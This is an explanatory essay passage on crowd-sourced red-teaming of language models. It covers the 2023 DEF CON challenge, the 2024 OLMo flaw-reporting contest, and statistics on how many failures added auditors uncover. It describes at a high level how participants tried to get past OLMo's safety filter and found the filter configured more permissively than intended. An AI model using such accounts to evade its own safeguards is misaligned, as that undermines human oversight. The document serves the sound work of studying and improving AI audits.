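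The best-known attempt to find failures with a crowd took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of the submissions aimed at faulty maths, 61% of those aimed at false geography and 45% of those aimed at false legal information.

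Participants held about 6.5 conversations for every attempt they submitted, and they presumably submitted the ones they thought had worked. The percentages therefore depend on how well people judged their own success as well as on how often the models failed, so 76% is not the share of sums the models got wrong.

The organisers changed the rules for 2024. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that participants reported flaws in one model instead of looking for single prompts that worked on several. The model was OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. A flaw meant behaviour that contradicted the model's published documentation, and participants had to supply evidence. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants filed 200 reports in two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

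Most reports failed at the first stage of review, most often because they gave one example of a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. If a prompt works on its only try, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%, even before allowing for tries that nobody reported. The reviewers began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. At $500 each, the whole payout would cover at most 14 systematic flaws, and the real number must be lower because the payout also included small awards and a $1,000 bonus.

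One security engineer won $2,350, nearly a third of the total. His first reports were single prompts too, and he was frustrated when the reviewers rejected them. After several conversations with the reviewers, he learned to demonstrate a general failure, and he won two of the $500 awards and the bonus. Feedback and small early payments may matter as much as the number of participants.

Most participants tried to get past the safety filter, as one would expect of hackers. One with a background in policy research instead asked OLMo for legal advice, which the documentation implied it could give. Some of the answers were wrong or invented, and the institute then ruled out that use in its documentation. Through the contest, the organisers also discovered that they had set up the filter more permissively than they intended. It prompted OLMo to refuse harmful requests instead of blocking them outright.

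### Whether more auditors find more

Adding auditors can only add to the list of failures found, but it adds duplicates much faster. Suppose a system has 30 failures. Each auditor has a 20% chance of finding each of ten easy ones, a 1% chance for each of ten harder ones, and a 0.01% chance for each of the ten hardest. If auditors work independently and report everything they find, the expected results are:

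| Auditors | Reports | Different failures found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 210 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | 2,101 | 21.0 |

Having a hundred times as many auditors uncovers only about twice as many failures, but someone has to read a hundred times as many reports. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. Their reviewers also had to check the evidence, because some participants' arguments did not match their data. The reviewers could do this only because the software had recorded every prompt and answer, including those participants left out.

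The kind of auditor matters more for the hardest failures. If one such failure is a mistranslation that a Kiswahili speaker would notice 20% of the time, adding that speaker helps as much as adding about 2,200 of the other auditors.

In practice nobody knows that the total is 30. Ecologists who count animals face the same problem, and one of their methods is to compare two independent searches. If the first team finds $n_1$ failures, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

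$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In the example above, two teams of 100 would each find 16.4 failures on average, with 14.0 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 19. Together the teams would have found nearly that many, and they might conclude that they were almost done when 11 failures were still undiscovered. The estimate is too low because both teams find the same easy failures, so their lists overlap more than they would if every failure were equally hard to find. Two crowds recruited at the same hacking conference would probably underestimate the total too. An auditor should treat the estimate as a minimum and choose a second team that differs from the first in languages, skills and ways of using the system.
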